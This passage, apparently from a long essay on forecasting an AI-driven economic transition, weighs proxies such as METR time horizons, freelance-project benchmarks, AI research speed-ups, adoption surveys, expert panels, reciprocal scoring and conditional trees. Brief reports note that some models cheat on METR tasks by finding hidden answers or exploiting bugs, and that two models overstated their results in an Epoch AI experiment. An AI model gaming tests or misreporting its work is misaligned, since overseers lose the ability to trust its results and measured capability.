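Developers have to build a capable AI system and people have to start using it before it can raise output, so measures of capability and use can change years before growth does. That helps them on the timing test, but they do worse than growth on fit, because growth is part of the transition itself. A high test score is evidence of a transition only if people then adopt the system, reorganize their work around it and produce far more as a result. If each step has an 80 percent chance once the one before has happened, a system that scores well leads to a transition only about half the time.

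### Automating science

In his 2021 essays, Karnofsky used as a proxy AI that could automate essentially all the human work behind scientific and technological progress. This is closer to the definition than an exam score, because new technology has kept output per person rising since the Industrial Revolution.

Vinding would be right that such automation could come gradually, at familiar rates of growth, if the last tasks took decades to automate. Suppose that machines do their share of research instantly and people do the rest at their old speed. Research then runs ten times as fast at 90 percent automation as it would without machines, and a hundred times as fast at 99 percent. If going from 90 to 99 percent took two years, the tenfold speed-up would be obvious. If it took 50, the pace of research would rise by about 4.7 percent a year, and growth would rise by less if discoveries also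 became harder to make. Karnofsky expected this step to be short. A forecaster using this proxy should therefore specify a speed of research, such as ten years' progress in one year, as well as the share of work that AI does.

Forecasters have also given inconsistent answers about automating research. Karnofsky cited a 2017 survey of 352 AI researchers whose median forecast was that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by about 2061. Their median forecast for automating AI research, which is one of those tasks, was about 2104.

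Karnofsky doubted that anyone could chart progress toward such a system, because experts would dispute what to put on the vertical axis. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* describes the same problem with existing measures, since a small change in a benchmark score can reflect a large change in ability, or the reverse. Karnofsky imagined a progression from AI that could do anything a person can do in one second to AI that could do anything a person can do in ten seconds, but he thought even this might be hard to extrapolate.

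### How long a task AI can complete

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced a measure much like this in METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. AI agents then attempt the same tasks. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, its researchers fit a curve to each agent's results and read off the task length at which the agent should succeed half the time. This length is the agent's "time horizon". The curve has the form

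chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

AI models are reliable only on tasks much shorter than their time horizon, the task length at which they should succeed half the time. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of about 17.4 hours, but Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists only 3.1 hours for tasks on which it should succeed four times out of five. Those figures imply that b is about 0.8, and on that curve the model would reach 98 percent reliability only on tasks that take a person about eight minutes or less. The eight-minute figure is illustrative, because METR has far too few tasks to estimate such high reliability. But one of the measure's main developers, writing for METR (2026), noted that some work is worth automating only at 98 percent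 reliability or more.

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length is doubling every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. METR originally extrapolated that models would complete tasks of a working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. At the current pace, starting from 40 hours in November 2026, they would do so by the middle of 2027.

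Time horizons are more useful for forecasting than their wide margins of error suggest, because they are growing so quickly. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, but at the current pace an error of that size shifts the date of reaching any given horizon by only about four months.

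Cheating is a bigger problem. Some models find hidden answers or exploit bugs instead of doing the task. When METR (2026) tested an OpenAI model in June, its estimate of the model's time horizon varied more than tenfold depending on how it scored the runs with cheating. That gap equals more than a year of progress at the current pace, so a forecast based on time horizons needs a rule for scoring such runs.

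It is also unclear what a steady doubling of AI time horizons means. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. Progress in ability could therefore speed up or slow down while the doubling time stayed the same.

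A long horizon on these tasks does not show that AI can do most jobs. METR compares the people it times to new hires or outside contractors, who know nothing about the project. Its original tasks are self-contained and have answers that a computer can check. Horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. The November update added more open-ended tasks, including one in which models designed new tests of AI. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of those tests useful.

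### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, introduced in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025), is closer to ordinary work. It tests AI agents on real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, and measures how often the agent's result is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent achieved this on 2.5 percent of projects in October 2025. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 percent by November 2026, and that two other leading models scored about 21 percent.

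A client who used the best model would save less than 41 percent of the cost, because someone has to check which results are good enough. Suppose a freelancer charges $600, an AI attempt costs $50, and checking it costs $100. If the attempt fails, the client hires the freelancer anyway. Trying AI first then saves money only if it succeeds more than a quarter of the time. The client would lose money with a model that succeeds 21 percent of the time, but would save about $98 a project, or 16 percent, with one that succeeds 41.3 percent of the time.

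The score could therefore rise a long way with no economic effect and then start to have one quite suddenly. The break-even point depends on the cost of checking, which varies by type of work. A client can judge a logo at a glance but may need an expert to check an engineering drawing.

Even a score of 100 percent would show only that AI can complete remote freelance projects that a client has already defined. Much of the economy depends on other work, such as deciding which projects are worth doing, managing colleagues and doing physical work. But a perfect score would be much stronger evidence of a coming transition than a high exam score, because clients were already paying for the projects being tested.

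### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Faster progress inside AI companies could give warning before the rest of the economy changes, but the evidence from the leading companies conflicts.

In October 2026 Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, reported no significant speed-up in its own progress. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The lab's capability index had risen at a steady rate. One new model scored above the trend, which the lab credited to more computing power and organizational investment.

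In an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The laboratory's position may have changed in those weeks, or Kavukcuoglu may have meant something looser than a faster trend. Both statements could also be true. If each advance is harder to find than the last, researchers may need more and more help from AI just to keep progress steady. The October report deserves more weight than an interview remark because it rests on a measured index, but AI could be contributing a lot even if the index is steady.

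Outside investigators from METR found a speed-up at Anthropic. They spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, examining test results, computing power and staffing, and interviewing about fifteen employees. They estimated that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Other ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. The investigators were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. They tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current speed-up to AI, but thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025 (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

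Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR added that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Informed people disagreed about whether Anthropic had met a numerical threshold in its safety policy, which shows how hard such a proxy is to resolve. The threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI. In early November the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had probably crossed it already.

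Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, also argues that doubling the pace of progress requires speeding up researchers far more than twofold. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and on how efficiently training uses that power. If the two contributed equally to past progress and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, efficiency must improve three times as fast as before for overall progress to double.

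Finding those efficiency gains takes both researchers and experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, so tripling the rate of discovery without more experiments would take nine times as much research labor. Doubling the rate would take four times as much. Allowing for ideas getting harder to find, Cotra guesses that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive.

This calculation relies on METR's estimate, so it is no more certain than that estimate. If progress had sped up by 1.4 times instead of 2, the same steps, before any allowance for harder ideas, would imply 3.2 times as much labor instead of nine. At 1.1 times, they would imply only 1.4. Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold, but such reports are weak support. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey of the company's staff in May and criticized the survey's small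 sample and wording. It also pointed to its own past research on how badly people judge such speed-ups. Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

Experiments can distinguish routine engineering from invention. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that humans had recently developed and the models had not seen. The models ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, even with prior knowledge of the method.

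Inventing the method from scratch is a good test because success would be hard to explain away. But it covers only one invention, and it stops working once models have learned the answer from published work. To track progress, Epoch AI would need a supply of new discoveries that no model had been trained on.

These results are compatible if AI speeds up research mainly where a computer can check the answer. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but cautioned that it may not have accelerated as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. In that case, AI could double the rate at which test scores rise while people still choose the research directions. The faster rise would reflect a real change inside the companies, but it would be weak evidence about when AI could do science by itself.

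### How many people and firms use AI

Surveys of use avoid some of these problems because statisticians can repeat the same question each quarter. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). The share is above 60 percent among computing and publishing firms.

More people use AI at work than one might expect from the figure for businesses, but most of them use it only occasionally. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) reports that 53 percent of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter, and that 16 percent, or about three in ten of those users, used it daily.

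A forecast that half of US businesses will use AI by 2030 would be easy to resolve, but it would fit the definition badly because it would count a firm that uses a chatbot to tidy its emails the same as one that has handed its accounts department to AI agents. Nearly every office uses spreadsheets, but people don't compare their effect to that of the Industrial Revolution. Surveys could fit the definition better by asking what share of working hours AI had replaced, although workers might find that hard to estimate.

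In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37 percent. Because any effect counts, a company whose gain had grown from 1 percent of profit to 20 percent would not change this share. Real gains can also fail to show up in profit. If every firm in an industry uses AI to cut costs, competition may force them all to lower prices, leaving customers better off and profits unchanged. The flat figure is therefore good evidence that benefits have not been spreading to many more companies, but weak evidence about how large they are.

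### From more code to more software

MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by as much as 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and that downloads did not rise to match.

One explanation is that writing code is only part of making software. Suppose coding takes 36 percent of the time needed for a release, and deciding what to build, reviewing the code and testing it take the rest. If AI makes coding 180 percent faster, or 2.8 times as fast, and nothing else changes, the total time falls by about 23 percent, which allows 30 percent more releases. Even if coding became instant, releases would rise by only 56 percent. The 36 percent was chosen to fit the result, and 180 percent is the top of the range, but the example shows how a very large gain in one task can become a modest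 gain in output.

Download figures suggest that the gain shrinks again between release and use. Programmers can publish more software without people wanting more of it. Downloads are an imperfect measure of use because they miss programs that companies write for themselves, and users may take time to find new software. Still, someone who measured only coding activity would expect nearly three times as much software and would greatly overestimate the change in what people use.

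### A lag or a misleading measure

AI's measured abilities are growing much faster than its effects on output. This could be a normal lag, like the decades factory owners needed to reorganize around electric motors, which would mean large effects are still coming. Tests could also overstate what AI can do in ordinary work, in which case large effects may not come. Both explanations could be partly true. In the AI Snake Oil essay, Narayanan and Kapoor expect diffusion to take decades and also warn that developers can build systems that beat benchmarks without being useful.

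The best evidence for the second reading comes from inside AI companies, whose staff have access to the latest models and know how to use them. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared task lengths projected from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own use of AI. For tasks on which AI succeeds 80 percent of the time, the projected lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

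Real work could be following the benchmarks with a fixed delay. If task lengths double every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap is a delay of about five doublings, or a year and a half. But Naam finds that the gap is growing, because the tasks AI could complete inside OpenAI lengthened much more slowly between June and October than the projections implied. Four months is a short record, and employees may give better models harder work, which would hide some of the improvement. If the gap keeps growing for another year or two on a fixed set of real tasks, the benchmarks overstate how fast AI is improving at real work as well as how much it can do now.

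The Remote Labor Index, by contrast, is evidence that AI is quickly getting better at practical work, at least on well-defined projects. Its projects come from real clients, and the best score rose from 2.5 to 41.3 percent in about a year. A quarter of businesses use AI, so wider adoption could still bring large effects.

Economists could test for a lag more directly by tracking firms that keep the same AI model for, say, three years. If the model was capable all along and the firms were slow to adapt, their productivity should keep rising as staff learn to use it and managers redesign jobs. If the tests had exaggerated the model's ability, the gains should level off early. Most firms upgrade too often for a clean experiment, but researchers could compare firms that started using AI at different times and now use the same model.

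Such a comparison might find that neither reading explains the gap in software. Even if tests accurately measure how well AI writes code and firms adopt it quickly, releases will rise slowly if people still have to review everything and decide what to build. Better judgment from the models would then help more than waiting. The open-ended tasks in METR's November update are an early way to look for such judgment. A rise in the number of AI-designed tests that METR's own staff chose to use would be a better sign of a coming change in output than another doubling of task length.

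## Tying proxies back to the definition

It would be easy to check whether METR's staff used more AI-designed tests this year than last, but the answer would be only weak evidence of whether a transition on the scale of the Industrial Revolution is coming. This is the trade-off between rigor and relevance that Tetlock described, in which the easier a question is to resolve, the less we tend to learn from its answer about what matters.

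One partial exception is the bet on 15 percent growth in US output per head, which has exact terms. Such growth would be strong evidence of a transition. But growth below 15 percent through the end of 2033 would be weak evidence against one, because the transition could come later or take another form. Forecasting researchers have therefore looked for ways to ask the vague question about the transition itself and still hold forecasters to account.

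### Letting a panel decide later

One method is to name the people who will judge the question, the standard they will use and the date they will decide. Courts do something similar when a law requires "reasonable care" and a jury decides what was reasonable.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a monthly survey of 339 experts. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs it, will ask the panel in December 2030 whether AI progress has been slow, moderate or rapid. The written standard describes each scenario in several paragraphs. In the slow one, for example, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person a day. In the rapid one, no freelance programmer can outperform AI. An ability counts only if AI is roughly as reliable as a professional and costs no more. If the panel no longer exists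 by December 2030, the institute will recruit another with the same mix of expertise: 40 percent computer science, 35 percent policy, 15 percent industry and 10 percent economics.

That mix is reasonable for judging what AI can do, but a panel judging an economic transition would need more economists and some historians.

The answers to even a careful panel question can be misread. LEAP asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario, and the average answer for rapid progress was 23 percent. The paper first reported this as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. But a forecaster who is certain that 23 percent of the panel will choose "rapid" gives the same answer as one who sees a 23 percent chance that everyone will. The institute later reworded the result.

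A majority rule avoids this confusion. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that more than half the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. But such a rule counts 51 percent agreement as a clear yes and 49 percent as a clear no. When a concept's boundaries are disputed, it may be better to score forecasts against the panel's split. If 60 percent of the panel says yes, the outcome counts as 0.6, so a forecast of 0.6 gets a perfect Brier score of zero and a forecast of 0.9 gets 0.09.

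LEAP has also asked a question very close to Karnofsky's definition, using the statistician Nate Silver's scale for ranking technologies by their impact on society. In 2025 experts gave a 32 percent chance that by 2040 AI would be at least a "technology of the millennium", like the printing press or the Industrial Revolution. By spring 2026 the figure was 35 percent. This level is hard to judge because its examples differ so much. The Industrial Revolution eventually transformed life expectancy and the printing press did not, so two panelists could agree about AI's effects and still disagree about whether it had reached this level.

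Garfinkel also defers judgement, to an economist in 2100 who is asked whether AI has contributed as much to American productivity growth as electricity once did. An organizer using this question would have to specify who chooses the economists, how many there are and what happens if they disagree.

The dispute over the Industrial Revolution suggests that the verdict would also depend on when the panel met. Suppose someone in 1831 had left instructions for a future panel to decide whether British output per head had grown by at least half since 1760. A panel meeting in 1962 would have said yes, relying on Deane and Cole's estimate of 87 percent, but one meeting in 1985 would have seen Crafts's estimate of 29 percent and said no. A panel in the 1920s might have thought the question irrelevant, since historians then cared more about the harm to workers.

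Both later panels would have agreed that Britons were far richer in 1900 than in 1760. Panels can therefore judge the total change over a long period more reliably than its speed or starting date. Garfinkel's question compares two contributions, so its answer could change if economists revised their estimate for either electricity or AI. The organizer could fix the figure for electricity now, which would make the question easier to resolve but lock in any error.

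A verdict in 2100 would also come too late for most of today's forecasters to learn from it. Panels could give provisional verdicts every twenty years, though the early ones would be the least informed.

### Scoring forecasters against each other

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a method that needs no verdict. An organizer recruits forecasters with strong records, divides them into two groups that can't communicate with each other, and asks each person to predict the other group's median forecast, with larger prizes for closer predictions.

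The incentive depends on what forecasters expect of each other. If Anna believes that the other group will research a question carefully and answer honestly, her best guess about their answer is her own best estimate of the truth, so she has a reason to work hard even on a question that nobody can resolve.

A forecaster who is rewarded for matching the others should be lazy if she expects them to be lazy. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters estimating how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero without doing any work, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modeling. Each outcome is stable, because anyone who changes their answer alone loses the prize. If everyone knows that at least one forecaster will always do the serious work, and that careful research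 would lead them all to the same answer, only the 500 million outcome remains stable.

Forecasters also have a reason to ignore what they alone know, such as an important article in an obscure language that the other group won't have seen. Large teams reduce this problem. If each of 50 people has an independent 10 percent chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is about half a percent.

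To test the method on questions whose answers they could check, the researchers asked 1,284 people online in early June 2021 to forecast ten quantities for June 30, including COVID-19 cases, the price of oil and the temperature in New York. They randomly assigned people to compete on accuracy, to compete on matching a panel of superforecasters, or to enter a prize draw in which accuracy did not matter. The table shows each group's median error relative to the prize-draw group's average, in standard deviations. Lower numbers mean greater accuracy.

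| Group | People | Best guesses | Full range of forecasts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prize draw | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Scored on the outcome | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Scored on matching superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Reciprocal scoring worked about as well as ordinary scoring for best guesses, and both did better than the prize draw. Ordinary scoring did slightly better for the full range of forecasts, which also reflects how uncertain people were.

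This is good evidence that the incentive makes people try harder. It is weaker evidence about questions without answers, because the superforecasters people were trying to match knew they would be scored on the real outcomes a few weeks later. With transformative AI, neither group would expect to be scored that way.

A second study came closer to this situation. In summer 2020, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 and how 13 policies or combinations of policies would change the number. Everyone's prize depended on matching the other team. The teams ranked the policies in a very similar order, with a correlation of 0.83, where 1 means an identical order. But the forecasters' median estimate for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the actual number was nearly 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000 deaths, and nearly 317,000 people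 had died by late September that year.

Skilled people can therefore agree closely about some parts of a problem and still be badly wrong about others. Nobody knows how many lives each policy would have saved, so the study could not show whether the agreed ranking was right. Karger and colleagues accept that such forecasts can rarely be checked directly. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 7 of 19 participants also said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, though usually something close to it.

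Reciprocal scoring is least reliable when everyone shares the same mistaken theory. In 1817, most economists would have said that growth could not last, so two panels of them would probably have predicted each other's answers accurately and scored well despite being wrong.

Vague terms also cause difficulty, because forecasters asked about a transition "comparable to the Industrial Revolution" would have to guess how the other group understood the phrase. They might settle on the most familiar reading, such as very fast growth, and their agreement would provide little evidence about other kinds of transition.

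### Question clusters and conditional trees

Another approach is to keep the vague question and add clear ones related to it. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* describes a proposal by Peter Scoblic and Tetlock to imagine several possible futures and write a cluster of short-term questions for each. The answers would give early signs of which future was emerging. A cluster for an AI transition might include questions about labor's share of income, energy use, and the share of working hours that AI has replaced. Several signs that point to the same future are more convincing than one, unless they share a cause. For example, a boom in building data centers could raise investment, energy use and output at once.

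A conditional tree states how much each answer should matter. Let T be the transition and X an event that people can check sooner. The probability of T is then

P(T) = P(T|X) × P(X) + P(T|not X) × P(not X),

where P(T|X) means the probability of T if X happens. Suppose X is "US output per hour grows by at least 4 percent a year for five years before 2040". A forecaster gives X a probability of 0.3, and gives T a probability of 0.6 if X happens and 0.1 if it doesn't. Then

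P(T) = 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.18 + 0.07 = 0.25.

The forecast for T rises from 0.25 to 0.6 if X happens and falls to 0.1 if it doesn't. A judge can score the 0.3 forecast for X in 2040. Its Brier score will be 0.49 if X happened and 0.09 if it didn't.

But scoring the forecast of X doesn't test the link between X and T. Suppose a second forecaster also gives X a probability of 0.3, but gives T a probability of 0.3 if X happens and about 0.23 if it doesn't, which also makes the overall probability of T 0.25. If X happens, both forecasters get the same score for X, even though the first now thinks the transition is likely and the second still thinks it is unlikely.

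The link also doesn't measure cause and effect. In their paper on reciprocal scoring, Karger and colleagues point out that a forecaster might expect more deaths if a government requires masks, because governments require them when an epidemic is bad. A sign like that can still be a useful warning, but officials should not assume that changing it would change the outcome.

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) used this structure to find better questions about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts and 3 superforecasters about events that would change their minds, and turned the answers into 75 questions that a judge could resolve. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their forecast of extinction.

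A question is informative in this sense if either answer is plausible and learning it would change the forecast a lot. In the example above, a forecaster who knows nothing about X expects a Brier score of about 0.19 for T. Learning whether X happened lowers the expected score by 28 percent, to 0.135. McCaslin and colleagues similarly measured the share of uncertainty that forecasters expected each answer to remove.

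Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. Even the best question in the study, about AI causing large-scale deaths without an effective response, would remove only about 6 percent of the uncertainty, compared with 0.3 percent for the best of the popular questions. These figures come from eight people, some of whose forecasts were snap judgments, and they reflect what the forecasters found informative rather than what predicts extinction.

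People who disagree about a risk may also want different evidence. The superforecasters, who were relatively skeptical, preferred questions about concrete harms. The experts, most of whom were very worried, gave more weight to advanced capabilities and to whether developers had made AI pursue the goals they intended.

The researchers suggest checking from 2030 whether forecasters change their minds as they said they would. Someone who said they would move to 0.6 but moves only to 0.3 has either learned something else since or misjudged their own views. This would be a useful test of consistency, though a forecaster could pass it and still be wrong about the link between the indicator and the outcome. Metaculus has put the extinction question online in its *Conditional Trees* series (2024), along with four of the most informative indicators, and the series stays open until 2100.

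### Where experts disagree about the link

The survey of economists by Karger and colleagues works like a conditional tree with three branches. The table shows the economists' forecasts of yearly US growth from 2025 to 2029.

| AI progress by 2030 | Average probability | Median growth forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slow | 38.6% | 2.0% |
| Moderate | 47.4% | 2.6% |
| Rapid | 14.0% | 3.3% |

Weighting the growth forecasts by the probabilities gives about 2.5 percent, the same as the economists' direct forecast, so their answers are consistent, at least as a group.

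Karger and colleagues split the variation in the surveyed economists' growth forecasts into its sources. Disagreement about which scenario would occur accounted for 0.3 percent of the variation, and disagreement about growth within a given scenario accounted for 16 percent. Most of the rest was each economist's own uncertainty. These results are evidence against Cunningham's earlier argument that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve.

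The scenarios are broad, so two economists who both imagined "rapid" progress may have had different systems in mind. Some of their apparent disagreement about economics could therefore be disagreement about AI. Even so, the result gives reason to doubt that capability tests will settle the argument, because these economists mostly disagree about the link between AI and growth, which is the part of a conditional tree that stays unscored.

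More recent LEAP questions add outcomes other than growth to the tree. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports a survey from June and July 2026. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert expects advanced economies to grow by 5 percent in 2050, compared with about 2 percent a year recently, and gives a one-in-ten chance of at least 10 percent. The median expert also expects American life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100 if progress is rapid, compared with 85 if it is slow. But forecasters expect life satisfaction to stay almost flat in every scenario. A panel asked in 2100 whether the change was "comparable" might therefore reach different verdicts on wealth, health and happiness.

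### The proxies applied to Britain, 1700 to 1850

Britain's history offers a rough test of proxies because we now know a transition followed. Suppose an observer had accurate yearly figures for coal use, cotton imports, men's occupations and output per head. The dates below depend on what counts as a signal.

| Proxy | What the figures would have shown | When they would have signaled a transition |
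| --- | --- | --- |
| Coal use | Half of all energy by the 1700s, then faster growth | About 1700 by its share, about 1800 by its growth |
| Cotton imports | Doubling in less than ten years | Probably by the 1780s |
| Men's occupations | A flat share in industry | Never, because the rise came before 1700 |
| Output per head | Slow growth until 1822, then faster growth | The late 1830s |

Coal would have been the earliest signal, but it would have given almost no indication of when growth would speed up. An official who took coal's share in 1700 as a signal would have had to wait more than a century for output per head to grow faster.

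Cotton would have given the most useful warning. Britain had to import its raw cotton, so imports must have risen roughly in line with cotton output, which grew by 7.6 percent a year between 1760 and 1800, according to Crafts's figures. A signal in the 1780s would have come about forty years before national growth picked up. But cotton was then only about 1 percent of the economy, and an observer would have needed a reason to think that its growth mattered for the rest of the economy.

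Occupations would have misled the observer completely, since the flat share would have suggested that nothing much was happening.

Output per head fits the definition best, but it would have been the last proxy to show the transition. Crafts and Mills estimate that trend growth rose by about three-quarters of a percentage point in 1822. The earlier formula implies that a change of that size takes about 16 years to detect. By the same formula, the faster growth that began in 1663 would have been detectable by the late 1670s, and its end by about 1735, so this proxy would also have given a false alarm.

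The test overstates how useful coal and cotton would have been as proxies, because historians choose them knowing how important they became. Someone choosing proxies in 1700 might just as reasonably have picked wool exports, shipping or the number of people living in towns. With enough candidates, some will give a signal by chance. If an observer follows 100 unrelated series and each has a 5 percent chance of a false signal, about five will give one, and the chance of at least one is over 99 percent.

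A fairer test of a proxy includes places where no such transition followed. Suppose the rule is that a transition is under way once no more than 40 percent of workers are in farming. England met this threshold in 1800, but so did the Netherlands in the 1670s, shortly before Dutch growth slowed. Forecasters choosing proxies for AI can reduce hindsight bias by publishing their thresholds now and checking them against other technologies, such as electricity and computers.

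Forecasters would still need to be right about what the proxies imply about a transition. In a conditional tree drawn up in 1776, T might be growth that lasts for another century, and X the use of coal-fired engines to drive factory machinery. An engineer might have forecast X very well. But someone who shared the classical economists' belief that growth must end would have given T much the same low probability with or without X, and so would have had little reason to change that forecast when steam-driven mills arrived.
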